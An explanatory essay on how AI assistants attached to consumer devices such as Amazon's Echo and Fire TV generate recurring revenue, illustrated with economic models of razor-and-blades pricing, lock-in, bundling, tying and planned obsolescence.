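# AI services attached to consumer devices, recurring revenue and user autonomy

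## How a device can go on earning money after it is sold

A smart speaker is a loudspeaker with microphones and an internet connection. The owner talks to it, and a voice assistant plays music, answers questions or turns off the lights. Amazon's Echo speakers, for example, use an assistant called Alexa. Since 2025 Amazon has also offered Alexa+, a newer assistant that runs on large language models, which are AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text and can hold a conversation. Alexa+ is an *attached service*, which is a continuing service that the seller of a device supplies through it after the sale. Phones, cameras, computers and wearables now come with attached AI services too, some free and some for a monthly fee. The income from these services can be *recurring revenue*, which repeats after the device is sold, like a gym's monthly dues.

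### One speaker and its income

The newest Echo Dot, a small speaker that Amazon (2026) put on sale on October 28, costs $99.99. An owner who wants Alexa+ on it can pay $19.99 a month for the service alone or join Prime, which includes Alexa+ along with fast delivery, video and music, for $14.99 a month or $139 a year (Amazon, 2026). A year of Alexa+ alone costs about $240, which is more than twice the price of the speaker and about $100 more than a year of Prime paid annually.

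Anyone can also chat with Alexa+ for free, within limits, on its website or in its phone app. This is a *free tier*, the part of an attached service that owners get without a further fee. Alexa+ has no free tier on Echo speakers, according to Amazon's help page *Activate and Set Up Alexa+*.

The *attach rate* is the share of device owners who pay for the attached service. If a hundred people buy a doorbell camera and fifteen subscribe to its video storage, the attach rate is 15%. The rate is hard to define for Alexa+ because Prime membership includes it, so a member who joined for the deliveries and never speaks to the assistant is, in a sense, paying for it.

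A device can bring in advertising revenue as well as fees. Amazon Ads' *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026) gives the example of an owner who asks Alexa+ for mirrorless cameras and may see a sponsored camera among the results. In June 2026 Amazon added ads that let the owner of an Echo Show, an Echo with a screen, complete a purchase without leaving the ad. Amazon Ads' *Order a pizza or buy concert tickets* (2026) describes a pizza order in which the assistant suggests toppings saved from past conversations. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in 2025 that advertising in Alexa+ conversations could serve "as a lever to drive revenue", according to Outlook Business' *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy to Bring AI-Driven Ads into Alexa+ Conversational Shopping*.

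Shopping is another source of revenue. Retail Dive (2026) reported figures that Jassy gave investors for the second quarter of 2026: US customers who use Alexa for Shopping, the assistant in Amazon's store, spend 40% more per order on average than those who do not, and shoppers who try Alexa+ join Prime at nearly 25% higher rates. These figures compare people who chose to use an assistant with people who did not, so they do not establish that the assistant caused the spending. People planning a large purchase may be more likely to ask for help with it.

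Data brings in money less directly. Amazon (2025) says Alexa+ has access to what a customer has bought, watched and listened to, as well as their delivery address and preferred way to pay. Amazon Ads lets advertisers use shopping, browsing and purchase records to choose who sees an ad. Amazon can earn money from these records without selling them, because they make its advertising worth more.

All of this grows with the *installed base*, which is the number of a maker's devices in use at a given time. Amazon puts the number of Alexa devices at over 600 million. An installed base creates an *aftermarket*, the market for products and services bought after a device and used with it, such as spare parts and repairs for a boiler, ink for a printer, or a subscription for a speaker.

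A firm with a profitable aftermarket may choose *razor-and-blades pricing*, which means selling a device at or below cost and recovering the money on what is later used with it. Cheap printers with expensive ink are the usual example. The 2026 Echo Dot does not clearly fit this pattern. It costs more than the previous model, as McNeal (2026) reports in *Amazon upgrades Echo Dot with a built-in smart home hub*, though it also contains more, including a hub for controlling lights and locks and a Wi-Fi extender. The higher price may still be below cost, but the only evidence on that is Amazon's accounts, which record losses on devices. A firm can also earn recurring revenue without razor-and-blades pricing, by making a profit on both the device and the fee.

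*Switching cost* keeps owners from leaving. It is what an owner loses in money, effort, data or function by moving to another maker's product. Someone who leaves Alexa, for example, has to reconnect the lights and locks, rebuild any automatic routines and tell another assistant about the household's preferences, such as dietary needs. Useful additions to a service raise the switching cost, whether or not the firm intended them to.

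### Bundles, ties and defaults

Complaints about attached services often run together a price offer, a condition and a starting setting.

In *pure bundling*, a firm sells two products only together, like a restaurant that serves only a set menu. In *mixed bundling*, it sells them both together and separately, like a burger bar that offers the burger alone or as part of a meal. Amazon sells a children's Echo Dot with a year of Kids+, its subscription for children, for $109.99, which is $10 more than the plain speaker. Alexa+ and Prime are a mixed bundle too, but Alexa+ alone costs more than Prime, which includes it. 9to5Google's *Amazon's 'Alexa+' is a $20/month upgrade unless you have Prime* called the arrangement a head-scratcher. Amazon may have set the $19.99 price mainly to make Prime look like the sensible choice, and Jassy's figure on Prime sign-ups suggests why it might want that.

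A *tie* is a contractual or technical condition that makes buyers of one product take or use another from the same seller. A coffee machine that reads a code on each capsule and rejects other brands has a technical tie. A photocopier lease that requires the office to buy the maker's toner contains a contractual one. A tie doesn't require a discount. Tying and bundling overlap in pure bundling, where anyone who wants one product has to take the other.

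A *default* is what happens if the owner makes no choice, such as the ringtone a new phone plays until somebody changes it. Owners can choose something else, but only if they notice that they have a choice.

A single purchase can include both a bundle and a default. In 2023 Amazon announced a smart display, the Echo Show 8 Photos Edition, at $159.99 with six months of a photo subscription, PhotosPlus. The subscription would then renew at $1.99 a month unless the owner canceled. The included six months were a bundle and the renewal was a default. Since the owner could cancel at any time, continued payment was not a condition of keeping the display. The distinction matters to anyone who wants to change the practice, because someone who objects to the bundle would ask for a cheaper display without the subscription, while someone who objects to the default would leave the price alone and ask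 that the subscription lapse unless the owner renewed it.

### Four ways to attach an AI service

A device depends most on a service when it does nothing without one. A personal alarm pendant that can only call a monitoring center is an old example. The AI equivalent would be a wearable recorder that outputs only summaries generated on the seller's servers.

More often, the device works but has *gated features*, functions it could offer everyone but that the seller opens only to those who pay a further fee. Some cars, for example, have heating wires built into the seats, but the heating works only if the driver pays monthly. On Fire TV, Amazon's line of television sticks and sets, Amazon reserves several Alexa+ functions for Prime members and Alexa+ subscribers. These include Routines, which chain several actions into one command, and access to certain moments from Ring home cameras.

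The AI service can also be *included in a wider membership*, as Alexa+ is with Prime. The owner may then never make a decision about the AI. Members pay the same fee whether or not they use Alexa+, so declining it saves them nothing.

Lastly, the service may be *free but switched on from the start, or hard to remove*. On August 19, 2026, Amazon began moving eligible US owners of Fire TV devices to Alexa+ automatically, whether or not they had Prime. TechRepublic's *Amazon Makes Alexa+ Free on Fire TV* (2026) noted that access on Echo speakers still required Prime or the paid plan. Amazon also activates Alexa+ for people who join Prime through Alexa, but those who join another way have to activate it themselves. A service that is switched on automatically is not necessarily hard to remove, so a critic has to check both. Amazon's help page for Alexa+, for instance, directs owners who want to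 deactivate it to a cancellation procedure.

A single product can combine several of these forms. Fire TV has a free assistant that users get without asking for it, and extra features that require a membership.

### Why a free user of AI is a continuing expense

*Marginal cost* is the cost of supplying one more unit. For a baker's next loaf, it is the cost of the flour and a little heat. For the photo-album program that once came with a new computer, it was close to zero, because once the program was written, the maker could put a copy on every machine and do nothing more.

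An AI model on a server is different because each request occupies expensive chips, so an owner who never pays a fee keeps costing the seller money for as long as they use the service. AI companies effectively lose money on each complex query, according to Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026), and they cap free accounts by tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. PitchBook (2026) estimated that the free tier of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, involved a subsidy of about $2.9 billion for 910 million non-paying users, or about $3.20 each. OpenAI does not publish the figure. At the same rate, 600 million Alexa devices would cost about $1.9 billion. This is only a rough indication of scale, since many households own several of the devices and a request for a kitchen timer presumably costs less than a long chat.

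The difference from older software is one of degree, since the original Alexa also relied on servers. The price of generating a token has fallen, Axios reported, but use has grown so fast that total spending keeps rising. Some AI needs no server. A chip in the new Echo Dot detects speech and filters out background noise, which costs Amazon nothing per request.

Still, the change in costs complicates any argument about motive. Consumer Reports observed that Alexa+ is the first version of Alexa to require a paid subscription, with Prime members exempt. A firm would introduce such a charge whether it faced higher running costs or simply wanted subscription income.

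### Three questions

The suspicion that firms attach AI services to keep earning from owners, at the expense of the owners' freedom, raises three questions: whether firms attach these services, whether recurring revenue is the reason, and whether the practice reduces autonomy. The answer to the second does not determine the answer to the third, since a firm could attach a service purely for the income and still let owners refuse it, or attach one for genuine engineering reasons and give them no way to refuse.

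A device's terms and settings largely show whether a firm has attached an AI service to it. The service is more likely to count as attached if it is switched on by default or if part of the product doesn't work without it. It is less likely to count if the firm also sells the device without the AI, or sells the AI as a wholly separate purchase. By this test, Amazon attaches Alexa+. Finding out how common the practice is across the industry would require a count, because a few striking examples can't establish that.

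It is harder to tell whether recurring revenue is the reason, because there are at least four rival explanations, each with different predictions. An assistant may work better when the same firm builds the device. Amazon, for example, lets an owner start a conversation on a speaker and continue it in the car. The fee may only cover the cost of the servers. The firm may be defending its market position against other assistants. TechRepublic discussed the free Fire TV offer alongside reports of a planned smart-home push by Apple and a screenless device from OpenAI. Or the firm may hope that a better assistant will sell more hardware.

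| Explanation | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Recurring revenue | Internal plans that justify the device by later fees, ads or orders; fees far above running costs | A service that stays free and without ads, with no income targets |
| Better integration | Functions that fail when another firm's service takes over | A rival's service that works equally well on the device |
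| Covering server costs | Fees and usage limits that follow running costs | A fee for a function that runs entirely on the device |
| Defending market position | Free offers that follow rivals' launches | The same terms where the firm faces no serious rival |
| Selling more hardware | Buyers who choose the device for its AI, and a profit on its price | A device that the firm knowingly sells at a loss |

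Several of these can be true at once, and a fee that pays for servers is recurring revenue whatever the motive behind it. The more useful test is whether the firm would still attach the service if it brought in nothing after the sale. Executives' remarks to investors are weak evidence of this because executives have every reason to talk up future income. A memo that managers wrote to decide on a price is much stronger evidence.

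*Autonomy* is a person's capacity to run their own affairs by their own reasons, with acceptable options to choose from. A tenant exercises it when picking one of several decent apartments, but hardly does when signing for one because the only other has no running water, although philosophers disagree about exactly what is missing. Evidence that the practice reduces autonomy would include buyers who want a speaker without the AI and cannot find one, sellers who start charging for a function that owners already had, and people who pay for renewals they would have refused had they noticed them. Evidence against this would include comparable devices sold without the service at a similar price, or a way for owners to refuse the service in one step without losing anything else.

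The Fire TV owners whom Amazon moved to Alexa+ paid nothing for the new assistant, but Amazon did not wait for their consent. Amazon reports that customers searching for something to watch now pick Alexa's top recommendation over 40% more often than they did with the original assistant. Better recommendations could explain the increase, but so could a greater willingness to accept whatever Amazon puts first.

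## Economic models of pricing a device and its service together

The legal scholar Randal Picker found in *The Razors-and-Blades Myth(s)* (2011) that Gillette charged a high price for its razors when it had the best chance to use razor-and-blades pricing. In the usual story, King C. Gillette nearly gave away his razors and made a fortune on the blades. From 1904 to 1921, his company held patents on its razor and the blades that fitted it, so nobody else could lawfully sell either. It charged $5 for a razor and a dozen blades, about a third of the average weekly industrial wage, and threatened dealers who undercut that price. Rivals sold complete sets for $1, the same price as another dozen Gillette blades.

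Picker cites a 1906 Gillette memorandum that describes "each razor sold paying tribute to the company as long as the user lives". Gillette's managers knew how much blade sales were worth, but they also wanted a good price for the razor. A high device price therefore doesn't rule out that the maker is counting on later income.

### Why a cheap razor needs a lock

Picker also objects to the logic of the strategy. If one firm loses money on razors to sell blades, a second firm can do better by selling only the blades. A free razor also doesn't keep customers from taking another firm's free razor the next month. Shavers throw away used blades, so they lose nothing by changing brands, but Xbox owners have games that won't play on a PlayStation. By this reasoning, a maker should sell a device below cost only if it can tie later purchases to that device.

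Gillette's later history doesn't fit the theory very well. Six months before its patents ran out, the company cut the price of its old model to $1. It sold 4.2 million razor sets in 1921, up from 2.1 million the year before. Other firms could soon make blades for those razors, and by 1929 the Sears catalog offered four compatible brands. Gillette's earnings rose anyway, although the theory implies that its blade profits should have collapsed. Picker calls the need to lock customers in a second "myth", but says he can't tell whether habit, better blades or something else kept them loyal. The episode is an imperfect test because Gillette launched a new patented razor at the same time and sold a million at the old $5 price.

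Many AI devices lock owners in to the maker's products, as Gillette's razors once did. A speaker that connects only to its maker's servers can't run another firm's assistant, and the routines and preferences that build up in it keep their value, more like a collection of games than a used blade. Dhebar (2016) argues in *Razor-and-Blades pricing revisited* that online search, hackers and global supply chains have made lock-in harder to sustain. That seems right for ink, which another firm can copy and ship, but it is less convincing for a service that runs on the seller's own servers. Owners can still get around this lock-in by using a different assistant on their phone instead of the speaker.

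### What lock-in does to prices

When several firms make similar speakers and each is the only supplier of the service for its own, competition over speakers may not keep the service cheap. Manufacturers, including Kodak, have argued in court that competition over equipment does keep service cheap, because a firm with expensive service would lose buyers to its rivals. Borenstein, MacKie-Mason and Netz (1993) examined this argument for equipment and repairs in *The Economics of Customer Lock-In and Market Power in Services*, and found that it fails even when buyers foresee every later price.

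Once people own a machine, they will accept a higher price for service as long as switching would cost them more. A 5% rise in the price of service may add only half a percent to the lifetime cost of a machine, so few will leave over it. New buyers can still go elsewhere, so firms compete for them by discounting the machine. If anyone can enter the machine market and no firm has a reputation to protect, firms sell machines below cost, charge the monopoly price for service, and make zero total profit.

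Owners are worse off than if the device and the service were both priced at cost, even if the discount on the device returns all the extra money they pay for the service. For example, an owner who would pay $7 a month for a service that costs $4 to supply will go without it at a fee of $10, even if the device is discounted.

Reputation restrains service prices somewhat, because a firm that hopes to keep selling machines has a reason not to overcharge the people who own them. In a version of the model with fewer, more distinct makers, the service price stays below the monopoly level. But it never falls to cost, or even approaches it as competition among the machine makers increases.

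Borenstein and colleagues use the model to explain what they call the "starving monopolist". Several computer makers of the time faced accusations of overcharging for service while they were losing money, and one of them, Wang, was in bankruptcy proceedings. Any profits from overcharging may have gone into discounts on new machines. The same could be true of a speaker maker today, so losses on the hardware don't show that the service is priced near its cost.

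The economist Paul Klemperer built much of the theory of switching costs, and its best-known result is a bargain followed by a rip-off. Suppose a device costs $60 to build and $40 to serve over its life, and an owner who switches brands loses $30 in time and data. A rival would supply the service for $40, but switching would bring the owner's total to $70, so the first maker can charge almost that much. Makers anticipate the extra $30 and compete for buyers by cutting the device's price to $30. The buyer pays $100 in total, which equals the cost of the device and its service. Buyers can do worse in some of Klemperer's other models, where both the early and late prices can be higher than they would be if switching were free.

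In some models, switching costs make a market more competitive. *Bargains Followed by Bargains* (2016) sets out when this happens if a firm must charge newcomers and existing customers the same price. Such a firm can't offer newcomers a bargain while charging existing customers more, so it has to weigh the two groups in every period. A service with one public monthly price is closer to this case than a service with a cheap first year.

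Buyers who expect a high fee will pay less for the device, which can give the maker a reason to limit what it can charge later. In the model of *Durable Products, Time Inconsistency, and Lock-in*, a manufacturer that can commit to selling its device only once may gain from letting in a competing consumable of somewhat lower quality, because buyers then worry less about later prices. A manufacturer that keeps producing the device benefits less from such competition, because having more devices to sell already gives it a reason to keep consumables cheap. A company may therefore let its speaker accept a somewhat inferior rival assistant and still plan to earn money after the sale. In general, however, Farrell and Klemperer conclude in their survey of this literature, *Coordination and Lock-In*, that firms probably make their products incompatible too often, especially dominant firms with a large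 installed base.

### Who pays for the discount

The buyers in these models anticipate later charges. In *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, Gabaix and Laibson asked what happens when some buyers don't. In their example, a hotel room costs $100 to supply. Guests ignore extras when they book, then spend $20 on parking, phone calls and room service, which are assumed for simplicity to cost the hotel nothing. Competition lowers the room's advertised price to $80.

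Now suppose an honest rival opens that charges $100, includes the extras and warns everybody about the first hotel's $20 charge. The warning doesn't win it customers, because a guest who hears it does best to stay at the first hotel and avoid the extras, perhaps by bringing a cell phone and taking taxis. If that is $10 worth of trouble, the stay costs the guest $90 in all, compared with $100 at the honest hotel. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing", and because of it a hidden price can survive even where firms compete hard and advertising is free.

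The outcome depends on the share of buyers who overlook the extra, the most a firm can charge for it, and the cost of avoiding it. Firms can profitably hide the price when the share of inattentive buyers is greater than the cost of avoiding the extra divided by its maximum price. For the hotel, the threshold is $10 divided by $20, or one half. If three quarters of guests are inattentive, the room sells for $85. Inattentive guests pay $105 in total, while the total for informed guests is $95, including the $10 cost of avoiding the extra. If fewer than half are inattentive, there is an outcome in which firms advertise the extra, charge only $10 for it, and everybody buys it.

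Someone who buys a discounted speaker and declines the subscription is like the informed guest, because other owners' fees have paid for part of the speaker. This complicates the claim that attached services harm people who don't want them, since in this model those people get the best deal, provided the subscription is easy to refuse. If avoiding it is as burdensome as paying for it, everyone pays, and owners lose both the subsidy and the choice.

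The size of the discount also depends on how long people pay without noticing. Gabaix and Laibson extend the model to buyers who eventually notice. Suppose a service costs nothing to run, 40% of owners overlook its $10 monthly fee, and anyone who knows about the fee can refuse it with almost no effort. Competition then lowers the price of each device by $12 if those owners notice after three months, or by $144 if they notice after 36. A fee on a card statement is easier to spot than the cost of ink. In a survey Gabaix and Laibson cite, only 3% of printer owners said they knew that cost when they bought the printer. But new buyers keep arriving, people forget, and firms find new ways to hide prices.

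If enough subscribers know the fee and think it worth paying, they can also cover the discount on other people's speakers, so the subsidy doesn't require anybody to be fooled.

### How many owners have to subscribe

How many is enough? Let *p* be the price of the device and *k* its cost. Let *T* be the number of months an owner uses it, *s* the attach rate and *f* the monthly fee. A paying user costs the firm *c* a month to serve, and a free user costs *g*. Then:

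profit per device = (*p* − *k*) + *T*[*s*(*f* − *c*) − (1 − *s*)*g*]

The first bracket is what the firm makes or loses at the till. Inside the second, *s*(*f* − *c*) is the monthly margin from owners who pay, and (1 − *s*)*g* is the monthly cost of serving those who don't. Setting profit to zero and solving for *s* gives the break-even attach rate:

*s* = [(*k* − *p*)/*T* + *g*] / (*f* − *c* + *g*)

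In a hypothetical example, a speaker sells for $50 but costs the firm $60, a loss of $10 on each one. Owners keep the speaker for 36 months. Subscribers pay $10 a month and cost $4 a month to serve, so each one brings in $216 after serving costs over that time. If free users cost nothing, the firm breaks even when about 4.6% of owners subscribe, or roughly one in 22.

If each free user costs 50 cents a month to serve, the break-even rate rises to about 12%, or one owner in eight. Over 36 months, that comes to $18 per free user, more than the firm lost on the speaker itself.

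| Invented speaker | Break-even attach rate |
|---|---|
| Free users cost nothing | 4.6% |
| Free users cost $0.50 a month | 12.0% |
| The same, but owners keep it for 60 months | 10.3% |
| Free users cost $0.50 a month, and the speaker sells at cost | 7.7% |
| Free users cost $1 a month | 18.3% |

When free users cost nothing to serve, as with traditional products, a longer-lasting device helps a firm that relies on fees. Keeping the speaker for 60 months instead of 36 cuts the break-even rate from 4.6% to 2.8%. If each free user costs 50 cents a month, the rate can't fall below 7.7% however long the speaker lasts, because the firm keeps paying to serve free users for as long as they keep the speaker.

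The rate in the formula is an average over the device's three-year life, so reaching it takes more subscribers if people cancel early. If subscribers typically pay for one year and then cancel, an average of 12% requires about 36% of owners to subscribe at some point.

A cheap AI device with a generous free tier is therefore a riskier product than a cheap printer. Its maker can charge more for the device, run the AI on a chip inside it, limit free use or find another source of income, such as advertising. If ads and orders from a free user bring in 50 cents a month, they cover the running cost and the break-even rate returns to about 4.6%. If they bring in about 78 cents, the firm breaks even with no subscribers. Ending the free service after a year would lower the break-even rate to about 7%, which gives the firm a motive to change the terms after the sale.

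The formula's weakness is that it treats the attach rate as fixed, when a lower price attracts different buyers. Zēgners and Kretschmer (2017), in *Competition with Aftermarket Power When Consumers Are Heterogeneous*, modeled this with game consoles in mind. A maker that expects large profits on games cuts the price of the console to attract keen players, who buy many games. But it can't tell them apart from casual players, who buy few, and if it sells the console below cost, it loses money on every casual player it attracts. Two makers competing this way can end up with lower profits as their hold over the aftermarket grows.

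For the invented speaker, a $10 price cut can turn a profit into a loss. If 1,000 people buy it at $50, 12.5% of them subscribe, and each free user costs the maker 50 cents a month, the maker earns a total profit of $1,250. Cutting the price to $40 attracts 500 more buyers, but only 2% of them subscribe, and the maker loses about $25,400 overall.

### Why a seller would bundle

In the models so far, every owner could decline the service. Some makers sell the device and the service only together. According to a well-known argument, even a monopolist gains nothing by doing this.

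An argument from the University of Chicago holds that there is only one monopoly profit to be had, and that tying a second product to the first only moves that profit from one price to the other. Whinston (1989), in *Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion*, sets it out with an example from Richard Posner. A customer will pay $1 for a computation that takes one second on a computer and ten punch cards. Anyone can buy cards for a cent each, so the only maker of the computer can charge 90 cents for the second of computer time. It could instead make the customer buy its own cards at 10 cents each, but ten cards would then cost $1, so it would have to give the computer time away. After paying 10 cents for the cards, it would keep 90 cents, the same as without the tie.

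The argument is valid but relies on strong assumptions. It assumes that other firms already sell the cards at cost and that a card costs the same to make whether a firm makes a thousand or a million, so the monopolist can't change who sells cards or what they charge. It also leaves out differences among customers, which a seller might exploit by charging some more than others.

Bundling can do that. McAfee, McMillan and Whinston, in *Multiproduct Monopoly, Commodity Bundling, and Correlation of Values*, credit the idea to George Stigler, and Adams and Yellen (1976), in *Commodity Bundling and the Burden of Monopoly*, developed it with a series of two-product examples. In a similar example, a speaker and an AI service both cost nothing to produce. The service also works on a phone, so people can use it without the speaker. The table shows the most each of three people would pay.

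| Buyer | Speaker | AI service | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $20 | $120 |
| B | $60 | $60 | $120 |
| C | $100 | −$30 | $70 |

C dislikes the service, perhaps because of the microphones, and would need $30 in compensation to live with it.

If the firm prices the two products separately, its best speaker price is $100, which A and C pay. Its best price for the service is $60, which only B pays. It earns $260. If it sells only the bundle, it charges $120, A and B buy, and it earns $240. C goes without a speaker. (The firm could bring C in by cutting the price to $70, but three sales at $70 come to just $210.)

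If the firm offers the speaker and service together for $120 and the speaker alone for $100, A and B buy the pair, C buys the speaker alone, and the firm earns $340, which is the most the three would be willing to pay in total. A is indifferent between the two offers, so in practice the firm might lower the price of the pair by a few cents. It could also list the service alone at $70 without losing anything, because nobody would buy it at that price.

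The bundle is useful to the seller because A and B value each product differently but value the pair equally. Schmalensee (1981), in *Commodity Bundling*, found the same benefit in a model with a large population of buyers whose valuations follow a bell curve. Pure bundling works by reducing the differences in what buyers will pay, but it apparently always leaves them worse off than separate sales do. Mixed bundling keeps the seller's advantage from pure bundling and still lets the seller serve people who want only one of the products.

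Suppose the firm in this example sells only the bundle but lets C turn the service off completely and at no cost. C would then pay $100 for the bundle, and the firm could sell all three bundles at $100 each. It would earn $300, which is $60 more than it gets when C can't turn the service off.

This result doesn't depend on the particular numbers. A firm that offers mixed bundling can always price the device alone so high that nobody buys it, which is equivalent to pure bundling, so adding the option can't reduce its profit unless offering it costs something. The firm also doesn't have to lose money on people who decline the service, because it can charge them the full cost of the device. A refusal to sell the device alone therefore needs another explanation. The firm may want to avoid the expense of making, stocking and supporting a second version, or it may want to shut out rivals.

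### Tying to shut out rivals

Whinston dropped the assumption that the tied product costs the same per unit at any scale. A rival with large fixed costs needs enough sales to survive, and a tie can take those sales away. The assumption of constant unit cost fits AI assistants badly, since a company must spend a great deal on training a model before it has any customers.

Suppose a firm has a monopoly on a speaker and one competitor in assistants. If it sells the two products separately, it loses only the profit on the assistant when a customer chooses the competitor's. If it has designed the speaker to include its own assistant, it loses the profit on the speaker as well, so it will cut the price of the bundle sharply to keep the sale. Expecting this, the competitor may decide that staying in the market isn't worth the fixed cost.

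This strategy works only if the firm can't easily abandon the bundle. Whinston finds that when all buyers value the speaker equally and the firm can stop tying at any time, tying gains it nothing over separate prices. The firm can commit itself by building the assistant into the hardware. The price war usually hurts the firm too until the rival leaves, so the strategy is profitable only if the rival does leave. It also tends to fail if many people want an assistant but have little interest in the speaker, because the rival can survive by selling to them.

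Posner's conclusion holds even when the rival has fixed costs, as long as nobody can use the assistant without this firm's speaker. A better rival assistant makes the speaker more valuable, and the monopolist can capture that value by charging more for the speaker. The conclusion fails if people could use an inferior speaker instead, or if the assistant has another use, as most assistants do on phones.

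A speaker lasts for years, and its maker may be unable to charge at the time of sale for everything that owners will later spend on services and upgrades. In a presentation at the US Justice Department, Waldman gave this as the reason why excluding rivals from the service can be profitable even when the device is essential. *Tying, Upgrades, and Switching Costs in Durable-Goods Markets* (Carlton and Waldman, 2005) builds a model around upgrades and the cost of switching.

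In their earlier paper, *The Strategic Use of Tying to Preserve and Create Market Power in Evolving Industries* (2002), Carlton and Waldman consider a monopolist that uses tying to protect its main product, in this case the device. Its rival sells only the complementary product now but could enter the main market later. Tying deprives the rival of the early sales that would have made entry worthwhile, so the monopolist may lose money on the tie at first and still come out ahead. An AI company whose assistant runs on other firms' phones and speakers, and which might one day sell its own device, is in much the same position as that rival. Carlton and Waldman also show how a monopolist can use a tie to extend its position into an emerging market.

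*Tying with Network Effects* (Choi, Jeon and Whinston, 2025) offers a more recent theory that requires neither a commitment nor a rival's exit. It applies to products that become more useful as more people use them. To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose one household values a speaker at $100 and another values it at $60. The maker has no production costs, so it earns the most by charging $60 and selling to both. This leaves the first household with $40 of value that the maker cannot charge for. The maker's assistant is worth $10 to each household and a rival's is worth $15. Either assistant is worth another $10 to each household if both households use it. If the speaker and assistant are priced separately, both households choose the rival's assistant, and the maker earns $120 from its speakers.

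Now the maker sells only a bundle, for $65. The keener household buys it even if the rival's assistant is free, because the bundle leaves it at least $45 better off and the rival's assistant at most $25. The other household would then be the only user of the rival's assistant, which would be worth only $15 to it. The bundle also leaves it $15 better off, so it prefers the bundle if the maker cuts the price by one cent. The maker earns about $130, and both households use its assistant even though the rival's is better.

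The argument assumes that the households won't buy the bundle and then use the rival's assistant. It also requires network effects strong enough to outweigh the difference in quality, which assistants may not have. A household gains little when its neighbor uses the same assistant, though more outside services may connect to a popular one. Choi and colleagues confirm that the Chicago argument holds, with or without network effects, when the products are complements and the speaker has no substitute. They add that tying sometimes leads more people to use the tying product, so it can raise or lower overall welfare.

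A firm may be able to disadvantage rivals without tying its products together. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) models a company that supplies AI to app developers while competing with them with its own app. It can give the developers slower or less capable service, or have its assistant send users to its own app. Either is profitable when the customers it wins are worth more than the fees it loses from developers who leave. A device maker that decides how well other assistants work on its hardware faces a similar calculation. However, the model has only one supplier and its numerical inputs are partly judgments, so Besanson's ranking of AI companies by their incentive to do this is closer to an informed guess than a measurement.

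### Which model describes a real firm

None of these models can establish whether a particular firm fits its assumptions. Kobayashi (2005), in *Not Ready for Prime Time?*, surveyed the literature on bundling and found that the great majority of papers were theoretical and made restrictive assumptions about who has a monopoly and how rivals behave. Many also left out ordinary reasons for offering a bundled discount. Later papers have relaxed some of these assumptions, but their models still show only what a firm would do if it had certain kinds of costs and customers.

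An outsider can usually see the price of the device, the fee and whether the maker sells the device alone, but the costs, the attach rate and the expected life of the device are mostly private. If the $50 speaker cost $30 to build instead of $60, it would look the same to a buyer, but its maker would earn $2 on an owner who never subscribes, even after paying for 36 months of free service, and would not need subscribers.

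## Economic models of how a subscription changes a firm's conduct after the sale

The maker of a speaker sets the price before the sale, but for years afterward it decides whether to fix security flaws in the device, which functions to keep free, and how easily a subscriber can leave. A firm that collects $10 a month from an owner has different incentives in these decisions than one that will receive no more money from that owner.

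### Why a monthly fee can be good for owners

In 1972, Ronald Coase described the basic problem with selling durable goods. Suppose one firm makes all the speakers. It first sells at a high price to the people who want one most. Once they have bought, it can earn more by cutting the price and selling to everyone else. Buyers expect the cut, so they wait instead of paying the high price. The firm in effect competes with its own past sales, because a household whose speaker still works doesn't need a new one.

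The firm can reduce this competition by making speakers that wear out sooner. Bulow's *An Economic Theory of Planned Obsolescence* (1986) showed that a monopolist usually gains from doing this, even though customers pay less for a product with a shorter life. When fewer old units survive, later prices stay higher, and early buyers will pay more for a product that holds its value.

Bulow gives an example with two periods. The price of using a unit for one period starts at $100 and falls by $1 for each unit in use. Units cost $20 each to make in the first period, however long they last, and $10 each in the second. A firm that rents out its units builds 45 that last for both periods, and earns $4,050. A firm that sells them makes 40 units, half of which fail after the first period, then makes 35 more, and earns $3,725. If it had built every unit to last, it would have earned at most $3,645.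 Early failure therefore earns the seller an extra $80, even though making units last would cost it nothing more. The firm that rents out its units has no such motive, because it owns every unit and bears the loss when one fails.

A monthly AI fee has some of the same effect as rent, even though the subscriber owns the speaker. Subscribers to the invented speaker's AI service pay $10 a month and cost $4 a month to serve. If a subscriber's speaker fails a year early, the maker loses $72, so it has a reason to pay for any repair or update that costs less than that. A firm that gets only the purchase price earns nothing from the repair and may lose the sale of a replacement.

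The fee also gives the firm a reason to keep the service good, because subscribers can leave at the end of any month. The firm can profit from improving the speakers they already own instead of saving improvements for the next model. A new customer risks only $10 to find out whether the assistant is useful.

The argument is stronger for AI than for most software because every answer costs the firm money. A firm that sold lifetime access to AI answers for a single payment would save money on every answer it didn't give, and would save the most by switching off the servers. Something similar happened with Revolv, a home-automation hub sold with a lifetime subscription. Its owners lost the subscription, and they were offered full refunds only after a public backlash, as Arbuzov, Kerman and Tenev (2025) recount in *From Planned to Dynamic Obsolescence*.

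This case for subscriptions applies mainly to owners who subscribe. If 12.5% of owners pay and each free user costs 50 cents a month, the maker earns an average of about 31 cents a month per speaker, so keeping a speaker working for another year is worth only $3.75. If fewer than 7.7% of owners pay, fees don't cover the running costs, and the maker saves money when old speakers stop working.

Longer-lasting products don't necessarily make customers better off. In Bulow's example, customers gain less in total from the renter ($2,025) than from the seller ($2,312.50), because the renter keeps its prices high. A firm with rivals has a reason to make its products last, since units already in people's homes reduce demand for competitors' products. According to *Marketing Channels and the Durable Goods Monopolist*, a monopolist that has to go through intermediaries prefers those that sell its product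 over those that rent it out.

### Keeping the free version worse

How much people will pay for a subscription depends on what they would get without one. A firm may therefore limit its free tier even if a better one would cost no more to run. Economists call a version that the seller has deliberately made worse a *damaged good*. *Pricing Damaged Goods* (McAfee, 2007) describes a Sharp DVD player that could play European discs, but the necessary button was hidden under a plastic cover on the remote control, which enthusiasts cut a hole in to reach it. Sharp sold another model with the feature available.

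*Damaged Goods* (Deneckere and McAfee, 1996) showed that selling a deliberately damaged version of a product can benefit the seller and every type of buyer. Suppose an assistant costs nothing to run, and 50 keen households would each pay $20 a month for it while 50 casual households would each pay $8. If the firm sells only the full assistant, it charges $20, serves only the keen households and takes in $1,000 a month.

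Now it adds a lite version that can't hold long conversations. This is worth $9 to a keen household and $7 to a casual one, and the firm charges $6 for it. Keen households could come out $3 ahead by choosing the lite version, so the firm has to cut the price of the full one to $17 to keep them. It takes in $1,150, the keen households save $3 each, and the casual ones get something worth $7 for $6. (The firm would do better still by charging $18 and $7, in which case the casual households would gain nothing.)

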